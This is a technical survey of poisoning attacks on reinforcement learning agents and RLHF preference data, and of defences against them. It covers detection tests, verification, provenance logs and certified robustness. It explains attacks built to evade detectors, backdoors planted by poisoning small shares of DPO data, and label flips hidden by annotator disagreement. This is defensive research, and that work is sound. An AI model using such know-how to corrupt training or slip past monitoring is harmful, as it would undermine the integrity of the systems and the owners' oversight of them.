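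Suppose mechanics restore the machine after every hour, so it is always in the good state. Fast running now earns an average of 8 an hour and careful running 6, each with a standard deviation of 1. The owner sets δ to 0.05. After 100 hours of unaltered rewards for fast running, averaging 8, the interval is 7.47 to 8.53. An adversary then starts lowering each fast-running reward by 3 to make the agent prefer careful running. After 49 altered hours, the average is 7.01 and the interval is 6.57 to 7.46. This no longer overlaps the earlier interval, so the alarm sounds. The adversary would have needed about 200 altered hours to bring the fast-running average down to 6.

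Forty-nine hours is a long time to detect such a large change. A likelihood ratio test that compared the rewards before and after each possible starting time would need only a few hours of altered rewards. The homogeneity test takes longer because it uses running averages, in which 100 hours of genuine rewards dilute the false ones.

Wang and colleagues proved that the test can protect two standard learners, UCB1 and ε-greedy. UCB1 favours actions it has seldom tried, and ε-greedy usually picks the action with the best average but sometimes acts at random. Protection depends on the first reward of the run. If that reward exceeds the target action's true average by more than β(1), then with high probability an attack that escapes the test will either fail to make the learner adopt the target or change the rewards by a total that grows in proportion to time. If the difference is smaller than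 β(1), some attack can pass the test and make the learner choose the target in almost every round, while changing the rewards by a total that grows only logarithmically.

In the example, β(1) is 3.12. If the agent tries fast running first, the test protects it only when that first hour earns more than 9.12, which happens about 13% of the time. If earnings varied half as much, the test would protect it about 81% of the time. The guarantee gives a detection probability of roughly 95% against an attack that almost always succeeds only if the first action's true average exceeds the target's by about 5.6 standard deviations. Lowering δ to reduce false alarms widens the intervals and makes attacks harder to detect.

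The theorems cover reward attacks that Jun and colleagues published in 2018 and Liu and Shroff in 2019. Both attacks push the average rewards of the other actions below the target action's, so their rewards no longer look like draws from one distribution. Wang and colleagues simulated the 2018 attack with 10 and 30 actions, for up to 20,000 rounds. The test usually detected it early enough to keep the learner from settling on the target action. Their own attack, designed to pass the test, went undetected to the end. They also constructed other learning algorithms against which a stealthy attack almost always succeeds, so the test's value depends on the learning algorithm it is used with.

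The 95% calculation assumes that no one can control the first reward, but an adversary who already knows the process and interferes from the start can change that reward too. In the reward attack on the original machine, every careful hour earns 5 instead of 6 from the beginning. Those rewards are consistent with each other, so a homogeneity test would never detect the attack.

A monitor could in principle run the same test on every state-action pair of a larger MDP. The margins would grow only slowly with the number of pairs, but the monitor would have few rewards from each pair, and an agent that acts on camera images may never see exactly the same state twice.

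*Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) considers a different manipulation, in which an opponent lures a learner with good rewards that later fall. A test for changes in the average reward can detect the fall if it is large enough. Such defences make the attack harder but do not rule it out.

### Checking a few rewards against the truth

An owner can overcome consistent falsification by obtaining some rewards through a secure channel or an audit, so that the adversary cannot alter them. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) examines how many such checks a bandit learner needs. The adversary in this paper sees each action and reward and can replace the reward with any value between 0 and 1.

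The simplest of their methods, Secure-ETC, checks every reward while the learner is exploring. Once it is nearly certain which action is best, it chooses that action for the rest of the run and ignores all further rewards. False rewards can't mislead it because it never uses an unchecked one. The expected number of checks is of order

sum over the inferior actions of ln(T)/Δ²

where T is the number of rounds and Δ is the gap between the best action's average reward and the inferior action's. For two actions with a gap of 0.2 and a million rounds, this is about 345, apart from a constant factor. With a gap of 0.02 it is 100 times as large. The length of the run matters much less, since going from 10,000 rounds to a million adds only half as many checks again.

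Rangi and colleagues proved that no method can use a lower order of checks and still match the best possible learning speed. Secure-ETC has a small chance of exploring until the end of the run, so they also designed Secure-UCB, which mixes checked exploration with ordinary choices and has guarantees of the same order.

If the learner has a fixed budget of B checks and the adversary can falsify every unchecked reward, the worst-case loss over T rounds with K actions is at least of order T × √(K/B). This is consistent with the logarithmic result, which treats the gap between the actions' average rewards as fixed, because in the worst case the gap is too small for B checks to detect. For example, ten thousand checks cannot reliably tell apart two actions whose averages differ by about 0.01, and choosing the wrong one for a million rounds loses about 10,000 in total reward. The loss can be smaller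 if the adversary also has a limited budget, but the main guarantee for that case assumes that the adversary commits to its changes before seeing which action the learner picks.

These methods make false rewards harmless without detecting them. An owner who can compare the reported reward with the true one can also detect the attack directly. Suppose the agent on the original machine runs carefully for 100 of its first 10,000 hours, and the adversary falsifies the reward each time. Auditing a random 5% of all hours would have only a 0.6% chance of missing every false reward. This would work regardless of the size of the changes, as long as the adversary does not know in advance which hours the owner will audit.

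Rangi and colleagues leave the extension to reinforcement learning for future work. Action poisoning would complicate that extension, because the rewards are genuine and only the recorded action is wrong. The owner would also have to verify the executed action.

*Bait* (2026) describes a way to probe a suspect reward function while training language-model agents. The defender plants responses and compares their average reward with that of the agent's responses. Like a watermark, this tests a channel with inputs that the defender chooses. Training with a harmful reward function made an undefended model steadily more harmful, while the defended model's harmfulness stayed about the same. The method raised many false alarms early in training, but they did not stop the model from learning its legitimate tasks.

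### Comparing suspect data with clean data

Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, went further and proved that if an attack poisons a dataset effectively, the poisoning can be detected. Their theorem applies to attacks on labelled data, such as photographs, in which a trigger makes the trained model give the label the adversary wants.

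The test uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives each input the set of labels it cannot rule out at a chosen error level ε.

1. Train one model on data known to be clean and another on the suspect data.
2. For a new input, find the set of plausible labels under each model.
3. Flag the input if the two sets have no label in common.

If the two datasets were independent and neither contained poison, the sets would fail to overlap with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)², or 9.75% for ε = 0.05. An effective attack makes them fail to overlap every time, whatever the adversary's computing power, because the poisoned model assigns high confidence to a label that the clean model rejects. This is less surprising given that Esfandiari and colleagues define an effective attack as one that separates the two models' answers in this way. The definition excludes attacks that shift predictions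 less.

Their experiments used CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, and GTSRB, a collection of traffic sign images. For each poisoning rate, they tested 500 clean and 500 poisoned images that neither model had seen. The table gives results for ε = 0.05.

| Dataset | Training data poisoned | Attack success | Poisoned images missed | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 0.002% | 69% | 48% | 0.4% |
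| CIFAR10 | 0.01% | 98% | 6.4% | 0% |
| CIFAR10 | 1% | 100% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| GTSRB | 0.002% | 1.5% | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| GTSRB | 0.01% | 88% | 27.5% | 0.2% |
| GTSRB | 1% | 99.98% | 1.7% | 0% |

The test's miss rate fell as the attack became more effective, as the theorem suggests. The test also worked against Witches' Brew, an attack that slightly alters some images so that the model misclassifies a different, unaltered one. That attack succeeded in 35 of 100 trials, and the test had a 9% miss rate and a 3% false-alarm rate.

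The clean data in these experiments were the training set before it was poisoned, which is the most favourable comparison possible. An owner who still had that set could train on it instead. Esfandiari and colleagues do not know how much clean data the test needs.

The theorem also fits reinforcement learning records poorly. It requires a finite set of labels, and the clean data must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their probabilities. Esfandiari and colleagues exclude time series and data with numerical targets, such as rewards. Each state in an agent's records depends on the last, so shuffling the steps destroys information. Whole episodes recorded under one fixed policy would be exchangeable, but a learning agent's episodes are not, because its policy changes as it learns.

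### Comparing environments and filtering outliers

Two proposals specific to reinforcement learning need less clean data, but the evidence for them is much weaker. In *Multi-Environment Training Against Reward Poisoning Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bouhaddi and Adi (2023) train an agent in several environments, assuming that an adversary cannot poison all the rewards in all of them. Their detector divides the variance of the observed rewards across environments by the variance expected without poisoning, and raises an alarm if the ratio exceeds a threshold.

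Suppose four environments should give average rewards of 4, 5, 5 and 6.

| Tampering | Observed averages | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 5, 5, 6 | 1 |
| Lowest average cut by 2 | 2, 5, 5, 6 | 4.5 |
| Highest average cut by 1 | 4, 5, 5, 5 | 0.375 |
| All averages cut by 1 | 3, 4, 4, 5 | 1 |

Only the second row would raise the alarm, because the detector responds to tampering that spreads the averages out. It misses tampering that brings them together or shifts them all equally. But the owner has to know the expected reward in each environment to calculate the expected variance, and comparing each observed average with its expected value would expose all three attacks.

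Bouhaddi and Adi assume an adversary who knows the environment and the learning algorithm, but do not analyse one who plans attacks to evade the variance test. They leave experiments to future work.

Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026), in *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*, simulate an agent that controls a radio transmitter and a panel that reflects signals towards users. The agent's reward is the users' data rate. When the agent is doing well, the adversary either reverses the sign of the reward or shrinks it.

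The defence first clips each reward to the range −2 to 2, similar to the range checks used against backdoors. It then discards any reward more than two standard deviations from the average of recently accepted rewards. The filter takes its starting values from the first 10 rewards, which Tashman and Cherkaoui assume are clean. Against sign reversal, the defence kept the average data rate higher and steadier than without a defence, and a stricter limit of one standard deviation also worked.

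Sign reversal is easy for such a filter to detect because it turns a reward of 1.5, for example, into −1.5. Shrinking a reward changes it less. In one of the paper's comparisons, shrinking held back learning more than reversal did, but Tashman and Cherkaoui show the defence only against reversal. Their adversary adapts to the agent's performance but not to the filter. They also don't report how often the filter misses corrupted rewards or discards genuine ones. If genuine rewards followed a bell curve, a limit of one standard deviation would discard about a third of them, and the limit would tend to tighten further because the filter recalculates it from accepted rewards only. Genuine rewards could also look like outliers after a sudden improvement in the agent's policy.

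Outlier detection failed more clearly in *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), which tested it on poisoned preference data for image generators. Each entry in this data records which of two images is better. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the detectors based on reward scores caught at most 8.6% of the poisoned pairs, and one caught 4.5%, slightly fewer than random flagging would.

### Records that reveal later changes

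A secure record of the data's origin can rule out some kinds of tampering without any statistics. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, built such a record for small reinforcement learning tasks. The system logs every transition and every update to the agent's network in a hash chain, where each entry has a short fingerprint calculated from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. Changing one old entry changes every later fingerprint. The owner must keep a copy of the latest fingerprint out of the adversary's reach, since an adversary who can rewrite the entire log can recalculate the chain.

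The chain cannot show that the entries were true when the system wrote them. Liu adds a second check, which runs the recorded actions through the simulator again with the same random seeds and requires exactly the same states and rewards. If the owner used a trustworthy copy of the simulator, this should also expose action poisoning. An entry that pairs "careful" with the result of fast running would not match the replay unless both settings happened to give the same result. Liu does not test the check against action poisoning, and warns that neither check proves the logger was honest. The experiments covered two standard tasks, balancing a pole and swinging up a two-part pendulum, and did not test replay on different hardware. The second check also cannot be used on a physical machine, because its runs cannot be repeated exactly.

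An append-only log, where the system adds entries but never changes old ones, does not necessarily reveal tampering. *VST* (2026) trains on such a log and explicitly does not claim that tampering would be detectable from it.

Larger systems have used provenance checks. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, trained a 32-billion-parameter language model by reinforcement learning, using computers that outside contributors supplied. These computers generated the model's attempts at mathematics and programming problems, and a central system trained the model on those attempts. The system had to guard against contributors who chose easy problems or substituted a model that took less computing power to run.

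Each contributor's computer submits a cryptographic summary of the model's internal activity along with the model's answers. A trusted validator recalculates that activity and checks it against the summary, up to 100 times faster than the computer generated the answers. Producing the summaries slows generation by about 1%. A fixed formula determines which problems each computer receives, so the validator can confirm that nobody picked their own. Contributors also sign their transactions with cryptographic keys, which ties each contribution to an account. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a similar check that answers came from the right version of a model.

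Rewards get less protection in this system. Jaghouar and colleagues describe a check that reported rewards fall within set bounds, but a false reward of ordinary size would pass it. A validator could recalculate the reward for a mathematics problem with a known answer, but not a reward that comes from a user's opinion or a sensor.

Other work aims to prove which data went into training. *Training Witnesses* (2026) uses random spot checks to show whether particular data were used, and presents this as less demanding than proving every calculation cryptographically. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) links proofs of training to records of the data's origin. It uses zero-knowledge methods, which can prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. An owner could use such proofs to confirm that a supplier trained on an approved dataset, but the proofs would still be valid if someone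 had poisoned the dataset before it was approved.

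## Learning well from corrupted data

An owner who cannot tell which records are false may still be able to train an agent that does well. This kind of training does not depend on detecting the attack, so it can work even against attacks that pass every detection test. However, it assumes something about what the adversary wants or how much it can change.

### Reasoning backwards from the attack

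An adversary who changes rewards as little as possible leaves a pattern that the agent can use. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2023), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, consider an adversary who knows the process and wants the agent to adopt a target policy π†. It replaces the true rewards R with false rewards R̂ by solving

minimise ‖R̂ − R‖, subject to: score of π† under R̂ ≥ score of π under R̂ + ε, for every other deterministic policy π

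Here ‖R̂ − R‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and ε is the margin by which the target policy's score must exceed those of other policies. A policy's score is its expected discounted reward times 1 − γ.

The agent sees R̂ and knows the transition probabilities. It can work out π†, which is simply the best policy under R̂, and then solves

maximise over π: the lowest score of π under any R that the attack would have turned into R̂

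One of the paper's examples has a single state and seven actions. The true rewards are 10 for the best action, A, 9 for another action, B, and 3 for the adversary's target, C. The smallest attack that makes C look best by a margin of 1 lowers the rewards the agent sees for A and B to 7, raises the one for C to 8, and leaves the other four unchanged. An undefended agent then chooses C and earns 3.

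A defended agent sees that A and B each trail C by exactly 1. An adversary who changes the rewards as little as possible lowers a rival only until it trails by the margin, so A and B may be better than they look. In every plausible case, the true rewards of A and B are higher than the observed ones by some amounts, and the true reward of C is lower by the sum of those amounts. If the agent chose C more often than A, some plausible rewards would make its average arbitrarily low. It therefore picks each action a third of the time and earns about 7.3.

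With several states, the agent applies the same reasoning to policies that differ from the target in one state. The problem becomes a linear program, which took 1.8 seconds to solve for 100 states. Banihashem and colleagues proved that the defended policy scores at least as high under the true rewards as under the false ones, and the agent can calculate its score under the false ones.

Their example has four states in a row. At each step, the agent receives a reward of −2.5 in the first state, 0.5 in either of the middle two, and −0.5 in the last. The best policy moves back and forth between the middle states, while the adversary wants the agent always to move right, which leaves it in the last state most of the time.

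| Policy | Score under true rewards | Score under false rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 0.34 | −0.03 |
| Target policy (no defence) | −0.42 | 0.11 |
| Defended policy | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The defence recovers about 60% of the loss the attack causes. It moves left from the third state 94% of the time, but moves right everywhere else, so it still spends long periods in the last state.

### If the adversary does not minimise cost

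Suppose the adversary in the seven-action example lowers A to 5 instead of 7. Now only B trails C by exactly 1, so the agent splits its choices between B and C. It expects to earn 7.5 but earns 6. This is still better than 3, but the guarantee no longer holds.

The agent also has to know the adversary's cost function. If any cost function is possible, the true rewards could be anything, and no policy has a guarantee. An adversary who minimises its largest single change can also leave the agent with no guarantee, because the agent may then learn too little about the true rewards from the false ones. The problem is tractable if the agent knows that the adversary minimises either the sum of the squared changes or the sum of the absolute changes.

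The agent doesn't need to know the margin ε exactly, only an upper limit on it. If its limit is too low, it adopts the target policy as though it had no defence. An adversary can cause this by choosing a margin above the agent's limit, though this requires larger changes. If the limit is high and nobody has attacked, the agent may mistrust genuine rewards. For example, with true rewards of 10 and 9 and a limit of 2, it would alternate between the two actions and earn 9.5 on average instead of 10.

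Noise also makes the defence less effective, because the defence looks for near-exact ties. In simulations, random errors added after the attack reduced the defence's benefit, although it still did better than no defence. A looser definition of a tie helped when there was noise but could lower the score when there was none.

A defence with a guaranteed score can still do worse than the target policy. In a 2021 preprint of the same paper, Banihashem and colleagues showed that the defence can roughly halve the loss from the attack if actions do not affect the next state and the defended policy scores nearly as well as the target under the false rewards. In some other processes, the defended policy does arbitrarily worse than the target under some plausible true rewards.

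### Defending against an adversary who adapts

*Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) treats the choice of margin as a repeated game. In each round, the environment sets new rewards, the adversary picks a margin and falsifies the rewards, and the agent picks an estimate of the margin and computes a defended policy. The adversary has no budget limit, and after each round it sees the agent's policy and how the agent selects its estimates. The agent learns only its policy's true score.

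The agent treats each possible estimate as an option in a bandit problem. Over T rounds with D possible estimates, its regret against the best fixed estimate is of order √(T × D × ln D). Up to a constant factor, this is about 770 for 20 estimates and 10,000 rounds, or 0.08 per round. If the environment can choose the rewards adversarially, no method can make regret grow more slowly than √T, even if the agent sees the true rewards after each round.

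If the true rewards are random draws from a fixed distribution, the regret can be much smaller. It is of order log T against an adversary whose margin never changes, and T^(1/4) or T^(1/3) against two types of learning adversary. However, to achieve these rates the agent must see the full true rewards and the adversary's strategy after every round, which few owners could arrange.

In a nine-state navigation task, the agent chose among 20 estimates and learned far faster than a learner that ignored the false rewards, which had to choose among all 512 deterministic policies. Nika and colleagues also proved that regret can grow in proportion to time if the learner ignores the false rewards or doesn't know which of two attack methods the adversary is using. Regret here is measured against the best fixed version of the defence, which may itself be much worse than the best policy.

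### Loss that grows with the corruption

Corruption-robust learning assumes a limit on the total corruption C but nothing about the adversary's aims. The learner's regret may grow with C. This regret is defined using the true rewards, even though the learner sees corrupted data.

Some dependence on C is unavoidable. Suppose one of two options always pays 1 and the other always pays 0. An adversary with C = 100 can make both appear to pay 0.5 for 200 rounds. During that time the learner cannot tell which option is better, so on average it loses at least 100 in one of the two possible cases.

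If the adversary changes only rewards, a learner can also achieve a loss proportional to C. Some learners have regret of order √T on the rewards they receive, even if an adversary chooses them. If corruption changes each policy's total reward by at most C, their regret on the true rewards is at most 2C higher.

Corrupted transitions are harder to handle. No learner can achieve sublinear regret if an adversary can change the transition probabilities arbitrarily in every episode. From the learner's point of view, action poisoning changes these probabilities.

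*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019) gave the first bounds for corruption of both rewards and transitions, with C multiplying √T. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* replaced the product with a sum, but the sum included a C² term. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) achieved √T + C for finite MDPs, which matches a known lower bound. The table applies these formulas to a million episodes with a maximum loss of 1 per episode, and omits constants, logarithms and dependence on the size of the MDP.

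| Work | Order of regret | C = 100 | C = 1,000 | C = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* | C√T + C² | 110,000 | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* | √T + C² | 11,000 | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Wei and colleagues, linear MDPs | √((1 + C)T) | 10,000 | 32,000 | 100,000 |
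| Wei and colleagues, finite MDPs | √T + C | 1,100 | 2,000 | 11,000 |

Wei and colleagues' method doesn't need to know C. It runs several learners, each built for a different amount of corruption, and chooses one to act in each episode. Learners built for heavier corruption are harder to mislead but perform worse on clean data. The combined method does nearly as well as the most suitable learner. For linear MDPs, they also reached a regret bound of √T + C, but only with a method that takes too much computation to be practical.

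### What counts as corruption

These bounds are compatible with the finding of Rangi and colleagues that total changes of order √T can redirect an efficient learner, because the two results count corruption differently. The reward attack on the machine that wears out required changes totaling only 1,000 over a million hours, because the agent seldom ran the machine carefully. But by Wei and colleagues' count, the reward for careful running is false in all million hours, whether or not the agent chooses it, so C is about a million and the bound gives no protection.

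*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) distinguishes a weak adversary, who fixes the corruption of every action in advance, from a strong one, who first sees which action the learner picks. For K actions described by d features, it proves that regret against a strong adversary is at most of order √(dT ln K) + dC, up to logarithmic factors. The dC term matches a known lower bound.

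If C counts only the changes to chosen actions, no learner can achieve such a bound for every C without knowing a limit on C in advance. If a learner has regret of order √T on clean data, an attacker can redirect it with false rewards that make a bad option look best, changing the rewards by a total of only about √T, as in the earlier reward attacks. A learner that can withstand more corruption has to keep trying options that look inferior, which lowers its reward even without an attack.

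Other recent work extends the range of problems. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) covers rewards whose noise is occasionally extreme. For MDPs with unknown transition probabilities, *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) proves a bound of order

U + √(UC) + a smaller term that does not depend on C, with U = H²S⁴A ln²(T)/Δ

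Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the number of steps per episode, and Δ is the smallest gap between the best action and another. The bound grows only with the square root of C, but that probably doesn't mean the true loss does. Wei and colleagues point out that an earlier bound of this form used a different definition of regret, and they add C when converting it to theirs.

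Bounds like this describe growth rates better than actual losses. With two states, two actions, ten steps per episode and a gap of 0.1, U is about 6 million after a million episodes, while the largest possible loss is 10 million if the learner can lose at most 1 per step.

### Corruption in stored data

A learner that works from stored records cannot retry an action to check a suspicious result. Theorists often assume that an adversary has corrupted a fixed share of the data. In *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, the adversary can replace the reward and next state in that share of records with any values, but leaves the original state and action unchanged.

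More data does not remove the error caused by corruption, because the number of false records grows with the dataset. Suppose two actions succeed 55% and 45% of the time. An adversary who can alter 5% of the records for each action can make both appear to succeed 50% of the time, so no learner can identify the better action, however many records it has.

*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) applies this model to a Q-learner that receives its data one step at a time. The false values can be of any size, and the method builds robust estimates from data that are noisy, corrupted and correlated over time.

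The problem is further from being solved for neural networks. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, report that even algorithms designed for corrupted data fail when the observations, or several parts of the records at once, are corrupted. They suspect that corruption leads training to parameters where a small change greatly worsens performance. A training method that avoids such parameters improved two existing algorithms on standard tasks under both random and adversarial corruption, but it has no guarantee against a worst-case attack.

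### Policies that vote

A certificate gives a figure for a particular agent, such as how many false records it would take to change one of its decisions. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first practical certificates against general poisoning of stored reinforcement learning data. Its basic method has four steps.

1. Assign each trajectory (the record of one episode) to one of, say, 50 parts, using a fixed rule that depends only on the trajectory itself.
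2. Train a separate policy on each part.
3. In each state, let the policies vote and take the action with the most votes.
4. Calculate from the votes how many changed trajectories it would take to alter the result.

Suppose 50 policies vote 34 to 16 for braking over driving on. Adding or removing one trajectory affects only one part, so it can move at most one vote, which cuts the lead of 18 by 2. After eight such changes, the vote is at worst 26 to 24 and the car still brakes. After nine, it could be 25 to 25, and the tie-breaking rule would decide the result. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because the old and new versions may fall into different parts. The certificate therefore covers eight planted trajectories but only four replaced ones.

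The owner can calculate this from the current data, even if they are poisoned. If the clean dataset is within eight changes of the current one, training on it would have led to the same choice. The certificate does not show that the choice is good, since all 50 policies may have learned the same mistake from clean data.

Voting protects least when the vote is close, so Wu and colleagues also tried adding up votes over several recent steps. In one of their examples, six policies split three to three, and changing a single trajectory could alter the decision. Over the last seven steps the vote was 36 to 6, and changing two trajectories could not alter it. Adding up votes helped in Freeway, an Atari game in which the right action tends to stay the same for a while, but it often did not help in Breakout or in a driving simulation.

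*COPA* can also certify a minimum total reward by searching every sequence of events that a given number of changes could cause. This works only if the environment has no randomness, and the search can grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

### Certificates from random noise

*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) adds random noise to training instead of splitting the data. It uses differential privacy, a technique designed to keep a trained model from revealing any one person's data. The noise limits how much a few changed records can affect the probability of learning any particular policy. Liu and colleagues train 50 policies with different noise and again let them vote.

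The method also certifies the expected reward. If rewards cannot be negative and an episode can earn at most b, then after a given number of changes

expected reward ≥ e^(−κ) × (J − bδ)

J is the expected reward without the changes. The privacy parameters κ and δ depend on the noise and the number of changes. If κ is 0.69 and δ is negligible, the agent keeps at least half its expected reward. The result also applies to random environments and continuous actions, which *COPA* cannot handle.

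The table shows results for one learning algorithm, DQN. The last column gives the average number of changed trajectories that cannot alter a decision.

| Game and method | Average reward | Reward lost | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, no protection | 20.1 | – | – |
| Freeway, *COPA* | 16.4 | 18% | 10.1 |
| Freeway, medium noise | 16.6 | 17% | 58.7 |
| Freeway, high noise | 16.0 | 20% | 102.4 |
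| Breakout, no protection | 385.4 | – | – |
| Breakout, *COPA* | 325.7 | 15% | 6.6 |
| Breakout, medium noise | 320.8 | 17% | 7.6 |
| Breakout, high noise | 268.4 | 30% | 16.9 |

For a similar loss of reward, the newer method certified almost six times as many changes in Freeway but only slightly more in Breakout. The loss also depends on the learning algorithm. With another algorithm, C51, high noise cut the Breakout reward from 389 to 103.

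Liu and colleagues certify that expected reward on Freeway falls by less than half with up to 7.17% of trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008% for *COPA*. The gap is hard to interpret because the *COPA* figure presumably comes from a larger dataset. Liu and colleagues' Freeway dataset has 976 trajectories, and 0.008% of that is less than one trajectory. *COPA* also certified individual runs, which had to be shortened from 2,000 steps to 400.

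The certified amount of corruption is much smaller when an adversary can choose individual steps to change after the data are collected. With high noise, the average Freeway decision withstood 160 changed steps out of the dataset's 2 million. The backdoor attacks of Rathbun and colleagues altered at least 0.1% of training steps, equivalent to 2,000 steps in this dataset.

### Choosing a protection

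| Protection | Assumes | Guarantees | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning backwards | Only the rewards are false, and the adversary minimised a known cost | True score at least as high as the apparent score | Some reward if there was no attack, and knowledge of the transition probabilities |
| Corruption-robust learning | Total corruption is small | Extra loss limited by a function of C | More exploration, and heavy computation for the best linear MDP bound |
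| Certificates | The adversary changed a limited number of trajectories or steps | The same decision, or a minimum reward | About 15–30% of reward in the DQN tests above, and the training of many policies |

Reasoning backwards suits an owner who understands the process well but has no control over the source of the rewards. It can withstand false rewards for every action, even though that much corruption would exceed any useful limit on C or on changed records. But it does not protect against action poisoning or edited transitions.

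Certificates cover every kind of edit to the stored data, including altered actions, and an owner can check them for a specific agent. They work best when the adversary controls only a few data sources, such as three robots in a fleet of a thousand. An adversary in the control channel can poison every trajectory by changing one action per episode, and a certificate that tolerates 59 poisoned trajectories out of 976 then gives no guarantee.

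## Corrupted human feedback in language-model training

Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, so developers of language models often derive the reward from people's choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers train a reward model, usually a neural network, to score answers to fit these choices. They then train the language model to write answers that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

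In MDP terms, the prompt is a state, the whole answer is an action, and an episode lasts one step. The environment provides no reward, so the reward function is learned from recorded human choices, and anyone who can alter those choices can alter the reward function.

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which r is an answer's score:

P(A chosen over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

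If 8 of 10 people prefer answer A to answer B, the best-fitting reward difference r(A) − r(B) is ln(8/2), or 1.39. If an attacker reverses one of those eight choices, the count becomes 7 to 3 and the difference falls to 0.85. Reversing three of the eight would make the answers look equally good.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a reward model. It replaces r(A) with β × ln[π(A)/π₀(A)], where π(A) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to answer A, π₀(A) is the original model's probability, and β controls how closely the new model stays to the old one. A reversed choice therefore affects the language model directly.

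### One label affects many answers

Real datasets rarely contain ten choices between the same two answers, and many contain only one, so the reward model has to generalise from similar cases. If the ten choices above came from ten different prompts, and the two answers differed each time only in whether they cited a source, one reversal would cut the bonus for citing a source from 1.39 to 0.85 across all prompts. In a finite MDP with a table of rewards, the error would affect only one entry. As in linear bandits, though, shared features can also hinder an attacker.

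### How many reversals matter

Experiments from 2023 and 2024 suggested that very few false comparisons were enough to corrupt a model. *SAFER* (2025) cites 2024 studies in which attackers planted backdoors in DPO-trained models by poisoning 0.5% of the data, and manipulated models by reversing 0.3% of the labels. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that PoisonBench, a benchmark from the same period, showed a log-linear relationship between the share of poisoned data and its effect. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that larger models were not inherently safer. Several of these attacks only planted backdoors.

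A later theoretical paper, *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), considers a more ambitious attacker, who wants the model to adopt a complete target policy. The attacker adds new comparisons, and the number needed grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. The total change needed to poison stored rewards can also grow in proportion to the dataset's size.

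*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, studies a more restricted attacker that can reverse existing choices but not add any. But the attacker knows the dataset and the features that describe each answer. The victim uses DPO to train a log-linear policy, in which an answer's probability is proportional to e raised to a weighted sum of its features.

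The central result concerns the gradient of the training loss, which tells the learner how to adjust its weights. Reversing a given choice always changes this gradient by the same vector, whatever the current weights are. To make the learner settle on target weights, the attacker needs reversals whose vectors cancel g†, the gradient of the clean loss at those weights. No vector is longer than 2β, so

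number of reversals ≥ ‖g†‖/(2β)

Because g† is a sum over all comparisons, it normally grows with the dataset. The bound therefore also suggests that the attacker needs a roughly fixed share of the data.

The paper also gives a certificate. No set of K reversals can produce the target exactly if

‖g†‖² > B² × [K + μK(K − 1)]

Here B is the length of the longest vector, and μ measures how closely the two most similar vectors line up, from 0 to 1. With B = 1, a hundred reversals can shift the gradient by at most 10 if μ is 0 and by at most 100 if μ is 1. In a random sample of 401 real comparisons, μ was 0.81, which limits the shift to about 90, while in a sample chosen for variety it was 0.26, which limits the shift to about 52. Varied data are therefore harder to exploit, but two near-duplicate comparisons are enough to push μ close to 1 and greatly weaken the certificate.

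The real comparisons came from Stanford Human Preferences, a Reddit dataset, and a small frozen language model, DistilBERT, supplied the features. The researchers picked 7 of 50 comparisons, or 10 of 401, at random, calculated the effect of reversing them, and tested whether their attack methods could identify the chosen comparisons. The shares of 14% and 2.5% were therefore design choices, not the smallest shares that work. In the 50-comparison case, retraining on the reversed choices moved the policy a distance of 0.224 from the clean one. The trained policy wrote no text, so the experiment does not confirm or replace the earlier figure of 0.3% for language models.

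### Honest disagreement can hide tampering

A CUSUM test requires a description of normal data, which is hard to give for people's choices because honest people disagree. HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, has about 160,800 training comparisons. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites a 63% agreement rate between the dataset's researchers and its annotators. If all comparisons were equally hard and people erred independently, each person would pick the better answer only about 75% of the time, so about a quarter of the labels would be wrong even without an attacker.

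An attacker who reversed 1% of the labels at random would lower the agreement rate from 63% to 62.74%. To have an 80% chance of noticing this at a 5% false-alarm rate, even an owner who knew the original rate exactly would need second opinions on about 210,000 comparisons, more than the dataset contains.

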